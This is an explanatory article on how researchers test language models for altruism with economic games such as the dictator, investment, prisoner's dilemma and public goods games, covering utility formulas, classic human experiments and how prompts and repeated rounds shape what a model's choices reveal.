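# Measuring altruism in AI agents: single-round investment tests and repeated games

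## What would count as altruism in a language model, and which games test for it?

Researchers who study altruism in language models take most of their tests from experimental economics. They have a model play a simple game in which it can give up points or money to benefit another party, and they record how much it gives. Typically, the model receives 10 points and can give any number of them to another agent, and the experimenter doubles the gift. If the model gives 3 points, it keeps 7 and the other agent ends with 6.

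Several explanations fit that payment. The model may place some value on the other agent's points. It may expect the other agent to pay it back, if the prompt leaves open that the two will meet again. It may be following instructions, since developers train chat models to be helpful and to do what a prompt says, and a prompt that casts the model as "generous" comes close to an order to give. It may be repeating a pattern from its training text, where stories and exercises about dividing money are common and often end in a near-even split, so a small gift may be the most likely continuation. Or it may have confused who receives the doubled points and given for reasons unconnected with the other agent.

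The difference matters in practice because companies now deploy models as agents. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, distinguish agents that assist human users from agents that interact with each other. An agent that shares a budget or a queue of tasks with others will have many chances to help them at a loss to itself. If this help depends on expecting something in return, it may stop at the last task, and if it depends on one word in a prompt, it may stop when someone rewrites the prompt. A user whose money the agent is spending may well want it to be less generous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, describe the difficulty as one of generalisation, since a generous choice in one game may reflect either a broad pattern of social decision-making or a response to cues specific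 to that game, and the choice alone is not enough to tell which.

### Behaviour and motive

In the broad sense, "altruism" means any behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry gives the example of a mother bear that risks her life for her cubs. In the narrower sense, which the entry adopts, an act is altruistic when it comes from a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Other motives can be present too, so a driver who slows down near playing children out of both concern for them and fear of prosecution still acts partly from altruism. Someone who returns a borrowed book on time because she promised to is acting morally but not altruistically, whereas someone who gives a friend a book because the friend will enjoy it is acting from altruism. The distinction between duty and altruism applies fairly directly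 to language models, since training may leave a model with a strong tendency to share because sharing is proper, without giving any weight to what the recipient gains.

Social scientists often use less demanding definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* entry takes two of them from a 2013 review by Christine Clavien and Michel Chapuisat. "Behavioural altruism" requires a benefit to others, a loss to the agent and no foreseeable compensation, regardless of the agent's psychology. "Preference altruism" requires that the act result from a preference for improving others' welfare at some loss to oneself, but that preference may be a means to the agent's own pleasure or profit. The standard philosophical account requires the desire for the other's welfare to be ultimate, meaning that the agent does not hold it merely as a means to something else.

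In these tests, altruism means a willingness to give something up so that another party benefits, for that party's sake rather than for a later return. "Giving" and "cooperation" refer only to behaviour. A game directly records what each player gives up and gains, but an experimenter has to infer the motive by changing the game until the rival explanations predict different choices. It is a separate question whether points matter to a model at all.

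### The altruistic weight and its rivals

Economists represent a motive by a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how much a player values them. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, uses a very simple one for altruism:

u = own payoff + α × other's payoff

The altruistic weight α is 0 for a purely selfish player and 1 for a player who values the other player's points as much as their own. Hashidate leaves out negative values, which would represent spite.

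In the opening case, the other agent receives 2 points for each point the model gives up. The model values those 2 points at 2α, so giving is worthwhile when α is above 1/2. The same is true of every point, so a player with this utility gives everything or nothing, except when α is exactly 1/2, where it is indifferent. Giving 3 points out of 10 needs another explanation, perhaps random error, points that lose value as a player collects more of them, or a dislike of unequal outcomes.

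Inequality aversion fits the choice in the opening case well. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* treats it as a separate model, and *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's version. With two players, utility equals one's own payoff, minus a times how far one is behind, minus b times how far one is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being ahead hurts no more than being behind (b ≤ a) and that b is below 1, since otherwise a player who is ahead would be willing to throw money away just to reduce the lead. In the opening case, a player with b above 1/3 gives up exactly 3 whole points. Each of those points narrows the gap by 3, and a fourth would put the player behind, at 6 points against 8. So a player who cares about the gap, and not about the other agent's welfare as such, would make the same choice that looked like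 moderate kindness.

Starting the other agent with 20 points separates the two motives. An altruist with α above 1/2 still gives, while an inequality-averse player keeps everything, because every gift now widens the gap. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate parameters for the two motives in its model of machine choices. One is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's payoff (a share of one half corresponds to α = 1). Another is the weight on the absolute gap, which is positive for inequality aversion and negative for inequality seeking. Further parameters describe how preferences turn into imperfect choices.

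Reciprocity makes a player's concern for others depend on what they are like. In David Levine's 1998 model, the weight a player puts on another's payoff combines its own altruism with the altruism it believes the other has, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much that belief counts. Such a player treats kind partners well and unkind ones badly, even when this cannot affect its own later payoffs. A strategic cooperator, by contrast, cooperates to earn more in later rounds. Conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if others do or seem likely to, describes behaviour and can result from either reciprocity or strategy.

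A player may also give for the satisfaction of giving, which economists call "warm glow", and be indifferent to what the gift achieves. Varying the exchange rate helps to expose this motive. Zhang and colleagues have one prompt in which the recipient gets 25 cents for each dollar the model gives up, and another in which the recipient gets four dollars. By the formula above, giving requires an α over 4 at the poor rate but only over 1/4 at the good one. A player moved by warm glow alone would give up the same amount at both rates.

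Norm-following is harder to detect. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, argue that personal norms, or internal standards of right and wrong, explain much human unselfishness in one-off anonymous games better than preferences over who gets how much do. On their account, describing the choice differently can change behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same, which a utility function defined only over payoffs cannot represent.

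### Four games

In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who cannot respond. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, gives a model between 5 and 15 dollars and lets it give away any whole-dollar amount. Bargaining can't explain these gifts because the recipient can't reward or punish the giver, but researchers still variously attribute them to altruism, fairness norms or concern for self-image.

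In the investment game, also known as the trust game, a sender with 10 points passes on any number of them, the experimenter triples that number, and the receiver may send some back. If the sender passes 4, the receiver gets 12; if the receiver then returns 5, the sender finishes with 11 and the receiver with 7. The sender may be hoping for such a return, so Capraro and Perc class the sender's trust as "strategic" unselfishness, which may bring a monetary gain depending on what the other player does. They reserve "pure" unselfishness for acts that bring no monetary gain whatever one believes about the other player, such as a dictator's gift or the receiver's repayment in a single-round game.

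In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The standard payoffs, with the row player's points first, are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. The α needed for cooperation depends on what the other player does. Against a cooperator, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the other 3 more, so it needs an α above 2/3. Against a defector, it loses 1 point and gives the other 4 more, so an α above 1/4 is enough. A player with α = 1/2 would therefore cooperate if it expected defection and defect if it expected cooperation. Hashidate concludes more generally that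 cooperation depends on beliefs about the other player as well as on altruism. A single defection is therefore weak evidence of a low α.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each member keeps tokens or pays them into a pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it equally. The version in Zhang and colleagues' prompts has four players with 20 dollars each, and every player receives half of the group's total contribution. A contributor therefore gets back only 50 cents of each dollar paid in, while the other three players gain 50 cents each.

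Applying the same utility function to all four games shows how differently they are priced:

| Game | Cost to the giver | Gain to others | Giving pays if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, per point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Investment game, per point, no return expected | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, other cooperates | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, other defects | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Public goods game, per dollar | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 |

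A player with α = 1/2 would give nothing in the dictator game and everything in the public goods game. Raw rates of giving therefore cannot be compared across games.

### Rounds and prompts

A single-round test has one decision and no later interaction between the parties. In a repeated game, the players face the same choice several times, so what one does now can affect how others act later. The prisoner's dilemma began as a repeated game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to make the idea more accessible.

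Repeated games differ in what players know about when the game will end. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses both common arrangements, a fixed length of 50 rounds and a 0.05 probability of stopping after each round. In the second, the continuation probability δ (the chance of another round) is 0.95, and a game lasts 20 rounds on average. Games also differ in whether partners stay the same. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) runs 100 rounds against a fixed opponent and another 100 against a shuffled series of opponents.

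A language model plays these games through text. The experimenter writes the rules into a prompt, the model replies with a word, a letter or a number, and a program reads the reply as a move. Van Duijn and colleagues call this program a harness, meaning the code around a model that builds its prompts, processes its answers and tracks the state of the game. The model does not retain earlier rounds by itself, so the program includes a record of them in each new prompt. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) combines the rules, the history so far and the question in one prompt, and adds both players' moves and scores after each of 10 rounds. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) starts each prompt with a fixed section containing the rules, the number of rounds and the player's objective, followed by a changing section with running totals and the most recent rounds (five in the published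 example). The experimenter thus controls what information the model has about past rounds and much of what it can predict about future ones.

The prompt's wording is also part of the test. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* disguises the familiar game with the labels "Blue" and "Yellow" to guard against memorised answers, but its prompt also tells the model to choose "ONLY to maximize your total points over all rounds". A model that plays selfishly may therefore just be following instructions, and one that cooperates may be trying to earn more points later. Zhang and colleagues' basic dictator prompt sets no objective and only describes the model as a decision maker who must divide 100 dollars with another player. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) gives the models each task in several neutral rewordings, since slight changes of phrasing can alter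 a choice. *Nicer Than Humans* uses comprehension questions to check whether a model understands the game before interpreting its moves as preferences.

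## What does a single investment decision reveal about concern for others?

A single round removes one reason for generosity, because players cannot benefit from a good reputation in later rounds. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, used a single-round investment game to rule out reputation, contracts made beforehand and threats of punishment as explanations for what players did. They also ran it double-blind, so neither the other participants nor the experimenters knew who had sent what.

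One round does not rule out repayment, however, because the receiver can still send money back within it.

### When sending pays

Suppose the sender gives up 1 point, the experimenter triples it, and the sender expects the receiver to return a fraction q of the 3 points. The sender's payoff changes by 3q − 1 and the receiver's by 3(1 − q). A purely selfish player considers only their own payoff, so they will send if q is above 1/3. At q = 0.4, for instance, each point sent brings back 1.2 points.

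When q is below 1/3, the sender expects to lose, and only concern for the receiver can make up the loss. With the earlier utility function, sending is worthwhile if

3q − 1 + α × 3(1 − q) ≥ 0

which gives

α ≥ (1 − 3q) / (3(1 − q))

For a sender who expects nothing back (q = 0), the threshold is the 1/3 given earlier. A sender who expects a fifth of the tripled sum back (q = 0.2) loses 0.4 points for each point sent, while the receiver gains 2.4, so an α of 1/6 is enough. At q = 0.3, the threshold is below 1/20.

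A player with α = 0.2 would therefore send everything if it expected a fifth back and nothing if it expected no return. The experimenter sees the amount sent but not q, so the same transfer can come from a player who cares about the other but expects little back, or from a selfish player who expects a large return. Keeping the money is ambiguous too, because a sender who dislikes risk may do so despite a fairly high α. The formula misses this because it uses only the average return.

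### The first investment game

In Berg and colleagues' experiment, 32 senders in one room and 32 receivers in another each got ten 1-dollar bills. If everyone cared only about their own money, receivers would keep whatever arrived, and senders, knowing this, would send nothing. But 30 of the 32 senders sent some money, and five sent all 10 dollars, according to the summary in EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Senders sent 5.16 dollars on average. Receivers returned an average of 4.66 dollars, according to Cox (2004), *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, so the average sender lost 50 cents.

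That return is about 30 percent of the tripled money, just under the break-even point of 1/3. A selfish sender who slightly overestimated the return would have sent money, and so would a sender with accurate expectations and an α of only about 0.05. Returns also varied widely. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than 1 dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partners had sent.

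Other experiments have produced similar returns. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, cite a survey by the economist Colin Camerer in which the profit from trusting is around zero. They point out that people who saw the game purely as an investment would keep making bad investments, and they suggest social preferences and internalised norms as other reasons to send money. But people who play only once can't learn from a loss, so they may send money because they are too optimistic about what they will get back.

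Berg and colleagues also gave a second group of participants a report on what the first 32 pairs had done. The 28 senders sent 5.36 dollars on average, hardly more than the first group, but receivers returned 6.46 dollars, or about 40 percent of the tripled money. At that rate, even a selfish player gains by sending money. These participants still played one anonymous round, but they had read how often strangers repay. People can thus expect repayment because they know what others usually do, even with no prospect of meeting the same partner again.

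### Taking away the chance to repay

Cox separated trust from altruism by comparing an investment game, in which 32 receivers could return money to the sender, with a dictator game, in which 30 receivers had no decision to make. In both games, the sender and the receiver started with 10 dollars each, and the experimenter tripled whatever the sender passed on. The participants came from a student database at the University of Arizona, and nobody played both games.

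Senders sent an average of $5.97 when the receiver could repay them and $3.63 when the receiver could not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). Cox attributes the $2.34 difference to trust. By his definition, senders show trust when they send more than they would if they were certain to get nothing back.

Hope of repayment can't explain the 3.63 dollars sent. Inequality aversion can't either, because both players started with the same amount and every dollar sent put the sender another 4 dollars behind. Altruism fits better, although the simple formula predicts that senders will give everything or nothing, and only 15 of the 30 did (11 sent nothing and 4 sent everything).

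The version of the game without repayment shows how much concern for the receiver can lead people to send on its own, but the difference between the two versions may still include some concern. We therefore can't conclude that about three-fifths of the money in the investment game came from altruism and the rest from self-interest. For example, the sender with α = 0.2 who expects a fifth back sends everything in the investment game and nothing when repayment is impossible. Cox's subtraction counts that whole transfer as trust, even though a selfish player with the same expectation would have kept the money.

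Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the comparison with workers from Amazon's online labour market, who had 1 dollar to send instead of 10. Senders behaved much like Cox's students:

| Participants | Can the receiver repay? | Average share sent | Sent nothing | Sent everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona students | Yes | 60% | 19% | 41% |
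| Arizona students | No | 36% | 37% | 13% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | Yes | 62% | 16% | 44% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | No | 36% | 33% | 17% |

*How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) also found that senders gave less when receivers could not repay, this time with participants in the United States recruited through the online platform Prolific.

The evidence on receivers is less settled. In a third version, Cox gave 32 people the same amounts that receivers in the investment game had held after the transfer, but no sender had chosen to give them anything. They could then pass money to a partner who had correspondingly less. They gave $2.06 on average, while receivers in the investment game returned $4.94. Cox attributes the difference to reciprocity, but one of his three statistical tests did not detect it, and neither Mayo and colleagues nor Drucker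 and colleagues found a significant difference. In the Mechanical Turk study, receivers returned 63 cents after a real transfer and 54 cents without one.

Repayment may therefore depend less on gratitude than it first appears, but it still isn't a good measure of α. As in an ordinary dictator game, returning money requires an α above 1, unless the receiver dislikes being ahead, which gives them a reason to return money at much lower levels of concern.

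Cox also discusses two objections from referees. The first is that a sender in the investment game may fear the anger of being betrayed and so send less than in the version without repayment. Cox replies that this would make his test conservative, because it would detect trust only if trust outweighed that fear. The second is that the comparison assumes people bring the same preferences to each version, but they may see the versions as different situations and apply a different rule of thumb to each. Cox leaves this objection to later research.

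Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked participants how they perceived the two games and found that people perceived the same game very differently, and that their perceptions also depended on the order in which they played. An experimenter testing a language model can avoid order effects by starting a new conversation for each game, but the model may still treat the two prompts as different kinds of problem. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4 percent in the dictator game but invested only 16.4 percent in the trust game.

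### Varying the price of giving

Even with repayment ruled out, a gift at a single exchange rate gives only a lower limit for α. Testing the player at several rates narrows the range. The exchange rate here is the number of points the player gives up for each point the recipient gains, and a player with the simple utility function gives when α is above it. So a player who gives at a rate of 1/2 but keeps everything at a rate of 1 has an α between 1/2 and 1.

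Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving from 1/4 to 4 in a dictator game with 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens with an anonymous partner under eight sets of terms, or eleven in the last session. For example, a token might be worth 1 point if kept and 3 points if passed, or the reverse. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision at 10 cents a point, so students had reason to take every decision seriously.

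Two of these decisions, each with 40 tokens, show how price changes can separate motives that look alike at a single price. The table gives the number of tokens that different players would pass, along with the actual averages:

| Player | 1 point kept, 3 points passed (price 1/3) | 3 points kept, 1 point passed (price 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about own points | 0 | 0 |
| Wants equal payoffs | 10 | 30 |
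| Wants the largest total (α = 1) | 40 | 0 |
| Average student | 12.8 | 8.0 |

A player who wants equal payoffs passes three times as many tokens when giving is expensive as when it is cheap, because it takes more tokens to bring the partner level. A player with α = 1 passes more when giving is cheap. These differences don't show up in the average. Andreoni and Miller found that 40 students (23 percent) were perfectly selfish, 25 (14 percent) always equalised payoffs and 11 (6 percent) gave the tokens to whoever gained more from them. The rest fell between these patterns, and Andreoni and Miller grouped the similar ones and estimated utility functions from their choices.

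The same data can also show whether a player has stable preferences. For example, a student might get 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 if passed to the other player, and keep them all, so the student gets 60 points and the other player gets 0. The student then gets 60 tokens worth 2 points kept and 1 point passed, and passes them all, which reverses the result. In each round, the student could have produced the other round's result with only 30 tokens. No fixed ranking of outcomes in which more points are better can produce both choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that appear only across a chain of several choices.

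Of the 176 students, 18 broke at least one of the consistency rules that Andreoni and Miller checked, but only three did so by more than a small margin. The students' consistency was unlikely to be luck. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78 percent of those making eight decisions broke the rules, as did 95 percent of those making eleven. In *Giving according to GARP*, a review of the experiment and its influence, Eckel (2021) judges that the experiment established that giving responds to price and income much as ordinary purchases do.

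Consistency is not evidence of altruism, though. A selfish player's choices satisfy GARP, and so do those of a player who always gives away half of the tokens without considering what they are worth. The second player's choices are identical to those of someone maximising the product of the two payoffs, so testing for GARP cannot reveal the habit. A researcher also has to check whether the number of tokens given changes with their value.

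A single α can also miss a change of sign. In their last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed the division of tokens and let participants choose the value of each point, from 0 to 10 cents. At 10 cents, a participant with 10 points would earn $1 and a partner with 130 points would earn $13. Choosing 6 cents would reduce these earnings to $0.60 and $7.80. Twenty-three percent of subjects were willing to give up money to lower another person's earnings. Someone like this may be generous when ahead and spiteful when far behind, so the starting amounts affect what a giving test measures.

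### Doubts about the dictator game

An investment game without repayment is a dictator game, and critics of that game doubt that gifts in it show concern for the recipient. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players 5 dollars and the dictator another 5. When dictators could only give, 71 percent gave something. When they could also take 1 dollar from the other player, 35 percent gave. When they could take up to 5 dollars, only 10 percent gave, and at least half took 4.50 dollars or more.

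Someone who prefers to give 1 dollar has no obvious reason to change that preference when taking becomes possible. List concludes that the set of options changes the social norm. When people can only give money or keep it all, giving nothing is the most selfish option, so they may give a little to avoid looking selfish to others or themselves. Once they can also take money, they can give nothing and still seem restrained.

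The result counts most against theories in which dictators give because they dislike being ahead, and less against the idea that α is positive. In List's games, each dollar one player loses goes to the other, so a player with α = 0.5, which is substantial concern by most standards, should give nothing and take the full 5 dollars. The experiment makes it doubtful that the original givers had an α above 1, but it does not show that their α was zero.

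List's last variation points to another motive, respect for what someone has earned. Dictators and recipients first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity. Only 6 percent of dictators then gave anything, while 66 percent neither gave nor took, and 28 percent (13 of 47) took money. An α that depends only on payoffs would not change with the source of the money, so respect for earnings better explains why so many left the other player's money alone.

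In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang varied whether dictators knew how their choice would affect the recipient. In the ordinary version, dictators chose between 6 dollars for themselves with 1 for the recipient, and 5 dollars each. Most chose the even split. In the other version, dictators knew their own payoffs but had to choose whether to find out, for free, which option was better for the recipient. Many chose not to find out and took the 6 dollars, although the information would have helped them if they had simply wanted the recipient to do well. This suggests that at least some people who share when the consequences are obvious do so because they feel obliged to or want to think well of themselves.

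There are replies to both experiments. List himself stresses that not all dictators chose the most selfish option; those who could take 5 dollars took about half of that on average. The option to take may also have suggested to dictators that they were entitled to the whole sum, which would change how they saw the situation without showing that their concern was never real. Andreoni and Miller's framework allows for this, since they expect preferences to vary with anonymity and how the choice is described, among other things, but to stay consistent within one setting. Avoiding information makes most sense for a dictator whom the information would have moved. A completely indifferent dictator would have no reason to avoid it, though also little reason to seek it.

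If α changes with the options and the description, as in Andreoni and Miller's defence, a figure from one dictator game describes a player in that setting and may not carry over to another. If the pressure to give something is equally strong in both of Cox's versions, it cancels out when he subtracts one result from the other to measure trust, but it remains in the 3.63 dollars that look like altruism.

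### An investment test without a return

The investment test that best isolates altruism is therefore a one-way transfer. The experimenter multiplies the gift, as in the ordinary investment game, but the receiver has no move and the players never meet again or change roles. The sender has to know all of this, because even suspecting that the receiver could repay raises q above zero and lowers the threshold for α.

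The other experiments suggest refinements. If both players start with equal amounts, as in Cox's version, a gift puts the giver behind, so a wish for equality can't explain it. If the sender can take points as well as give them, sending nothing is no longer the most selfish choice. Using several multipliers gives a range for α instead of a single threshold. A player who sends points when the experimenter triples them but not when the experimenter doubles them has an α between 1/3 and 1/2, provided it sends them out of concern for the receiver.

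## Why can selfish players cooperate when a game is repeated?

A one-way transfer tests for altruism by removing any chance of repayment. Repeating a game brings that chance back, since a partner can later reward or punish what a player does now. In the prisoner's dilemma, this can lead a player with no concern for others to cooperate for a long time.

### The threat of losing a partner

Suppose the game has the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating until the player defects once and then defecting for good. After each round, another follows with probability δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) traces this kind of random ending to a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan.

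Defecting earns a selfish player 2 extra points now (5 instead of 3) and costs it 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). It therefore pays to cooperate if the player can expect at least one more round on average. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1 at δ = 0.5. Comparing the expected totals gives the same answer:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

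At δ = 0.9, cooperating brings 30 points on average and defecting brings 14. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the expected points from then on are still 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

A selfish player can have reason to cooperate without knowing the partner's strategy. Suppose the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, and the player cooperates until the partner defects, then always defects. At δ = 0.9, this earns the player 16 points more than always defecting if the partner plays grim trigger, and 1 point less if the partner always defects. So the player should cooperate in the first round if it thinks the chance of grim trigger is at least 1 in 17. At δ = 0.6 the possible gain is only 1 point, so the chance has to be at least a half.

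The threshold also depends on how the partner punishes defection. A tit-for-tat partner starts by cooperating and then copies the player's last move, so a player can defect once, cooperate during one round of punishment, and return to mutual cooperation. The player earns 5 and then 0 points in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3, which raises the threshold for steady cooperation to δ = 2/3.

None of this guarantees cooperation. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is the best reply at any δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette stress that most people may still defect when cooperation is possible in equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Defection at δ = 0.9 may therefore reflect pessimism about the partner rather than a low α.

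### Adding the altruistic weight

A player with altruistic weight α values mutual cooperation at 3 + 3α and mutual defection at 1 + α. Defecting on a cooperator is still worth 5, because the partner gets nothing. Against a grim-trigger partner, the condition for cooperating becomes

3(1 + α)/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 + α)/(1 − δ)

δ ≥ (2 − 3α)/(4 − α)

Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, derive the general version of this formula. With α = 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.37. Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012), in *Patience or Fairness?*, similarly find that concern for fairness can substitute for patience in sustaining cooperation.

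The table compares the value that a selfish player and a player with α = 0.2 would place on each course of action, again with a grim-trigger partner:

| Chance of another round | Selfish: cooperate | Selfish: defect | α = 0.2: cooperate | α = 0.2: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 (one round) | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| δ = 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 | 6 | 5.8 |
| δ = 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 36 | 15.8 |

Both players defect in a single round and both cooperate at δ = 0.9, so neither setting distinguishes them. Their choices differ only when δ is between about 0.37 and 0.5, and the test works there only if the player reasons correctly. At δ = 0.4, the better choice earns either player less than 1 point more than the alternative, so a small error in estimating the length of the game could change the player's choice. The player also has to know how the partner will react. With a tit-for-tat partner, both would defect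 at δ = 0.4, and their choices would differ only when δ is between about 0.54 and 0.67.

More altruism can make cooperation harder, because an altruist may be unwilling to punish. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that this reluctance makes it hard for altruists to enforce agreements. With the payoffs used here, a player with α above 1/4 would rather cooperate with a defector than defect in return, so its threat to defect forever is not credible and the formula above no longer applies. Two players with α = 0.4 would each still be tempted to defect on a cooperator, and each would cooperate with a partner who defected. They would need some other punishment to sustain cooperation, whereas two selfish players at δ = 0.9 could rely on grim trigger. Alger and Weibull also analyze a game about sharing goods in which greater altruism raises the δ needed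 for cooperation.

### What cooperation requires in a single round

With no later rounds, a player needs, as before, an α of at least 2/3 to cooperate if the partner cooperates and at least 1/4 if the partner defects. A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p needs an α of at least (1 + p)/(4 − p), which is about 0.43 at p = 1/2. Cooperation in a single-round game is therefore much stronger evidence of altruism than cooperation in a repeated game at δ = 0.9, but the experimenter needs to know p to judge how strong. If the player might have expected defection, cooperation shows only that α is at least 1/4.

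Different payoffs can remove this dependence on beliefs. In one set of experiments in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (2026), Pal, Mallela and colleagues gave 10 points for mutual cooperation, x for mutual defection, 10 + x for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Whatever the partner does, cooperating gives the player x fewer points than defecting and gives the partner 10 more. In a single round, the threshold for α is therefore x/10 for every value of p.

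### When both players know the last round

If two selfish players both know that the game will last exactly ten rounds, neither can be punished later for defecting in round 10. Both defect in that round, since defecting earns more whatever the partner does. In round 9, both know that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating can't earn them anything later and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This argument is called backward induction, and it holds for any fixed number of rounds that both players know in advance.

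A little altruism does not change the result. Two players with α = 0.2 are below both single-round thresholds, so they would defect in round 10 and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round.

However, the argument assumes that each player is sure that the other will defect at the end, that the other is equally sure about them, and so on without limit. Game theorists call this common knowledge. The length of the game must also be common knowledge, and *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from that assumption is enough to make cooperation possible.

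### The 1982 reputation model

People often cooperate in games with a known end. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) asked whether selfish players could have a reason to do so. In their main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, though the other may in fact be entirely selfish.

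If that selfish player departs from tit-for-tat, the partner learns that it is selfish, and by backward induction both defect for the rest of the game. By imitating tit-for-tat, the selfish player keeps the partner unsure and continues to earn the rewards of mutual cooperation. The partner cooperates because it is facing either a real tit-for-tat player or a selfish one who behaves like one for now. Near the end, too few rounds remain to make the imitation worthwhile.

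*Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) illustrates the trade-off with a two-round example. Suppose that everyone cooperates in round 1, that a share r of players are conditional cooperators, who cooperate again in round 2 if their partner cooperated in round 1, and that the rest are selfish. With the standard payoffs, a selfish player gives up 2 points by cooperating in round 1. If its partner is a conditional cooperator, it can then defect in round 2 and earn 5 points instead of 1. Cooperating in round 1 is therefore worthwhile if 4r is at least 2, which means that at least half of the players must be conditional cooperators.

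In longer games, selfish players can cooperate even if far fewer partners are conditional cooperators. Cooper and colleagues give equations for an equilibrium in which selfish players defect with some probability in each round, so a partner who keeps cooperating looks more and more trustworthy. For ten rounds and the payoffs used here, one solution requires only that players believe about 1 partner in 100 is a conditional cooperator. Selfish players then cooperate in the first round nearly two-thirds of the time.

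Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a player's partner plays tit-for-tat, their formula limits defection to the last 63 rounds, whether the game has 100 rounds or 1,000. This assumes that the players don't settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both. They note that the limit is loose. In one example, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, but they expect defection only in the final one.

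Cooperation can survive even if the partner knows that the other player is selfish, as long as the selfish player isn't sure that the partner knows. The selfish player keeps imitating a cooperative player in the hope of deceiving the partner, and the partner pretends to be deceived because it also benefits from cooperating.

The model depends on what kind of cooperator the players think they may be facing. If kind partners cooperated no matter what, a selfish player could defect from the first round without losing their cooperation, and would gain nothing from a good reputation. Cooper and colleagues therefore conclude that the possible kind partners must answer defection with defection. Simple altruists don't do this at the standard payoffs. Those with an α above 2/3 cooperate with everyone, and those with an α between 1/4 and 2/3 cooperate only when they expect defection.

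In a second model, Kreps and colleagues replace the tit-for-tat player with one who "enjoys" cooperation when the partner also cooperates. Selfish players can again cooperate until near the end, but only if each is uncertain about the other. Even then, some equilibria have no lasting cooperation. *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2013) describes a related case in which a player who doesn't care about fairness cooperates at first to pass as someone who does.

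Experiments on people have produced mixed evidence for the reputation model. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that it predicted behaviour well, while Cooper and colleagues found that cooperation fell more slowly than it predicted. Even the possibility that the model is right matters for a test of altruism, because it means that a player who cooperates for nine rounds out of ten may have an α of zero.

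### Signs that separate the motives

A selfish player will defect in a round it knows is the last, no matter how long it has cooperated. A player who expects its partner to cooperate in that round will do the same only if its α is at least 2/3, as in a single-round game. Defection is less informative, because a somewhat altruistic player with α = 0.2 would defect too.

A player may cooperate in the last round for other reasons. It may be repaying nine rounds of good treatment. *Fairness in Repeated Games* shows that players who want to help those who have been kind to them can cooperate in every round of a game with a known end. The player may also have overlooked the ending. Pal and colleagues told five language models to expect exactly ten rounds, and only GPT-5 defected in the last.

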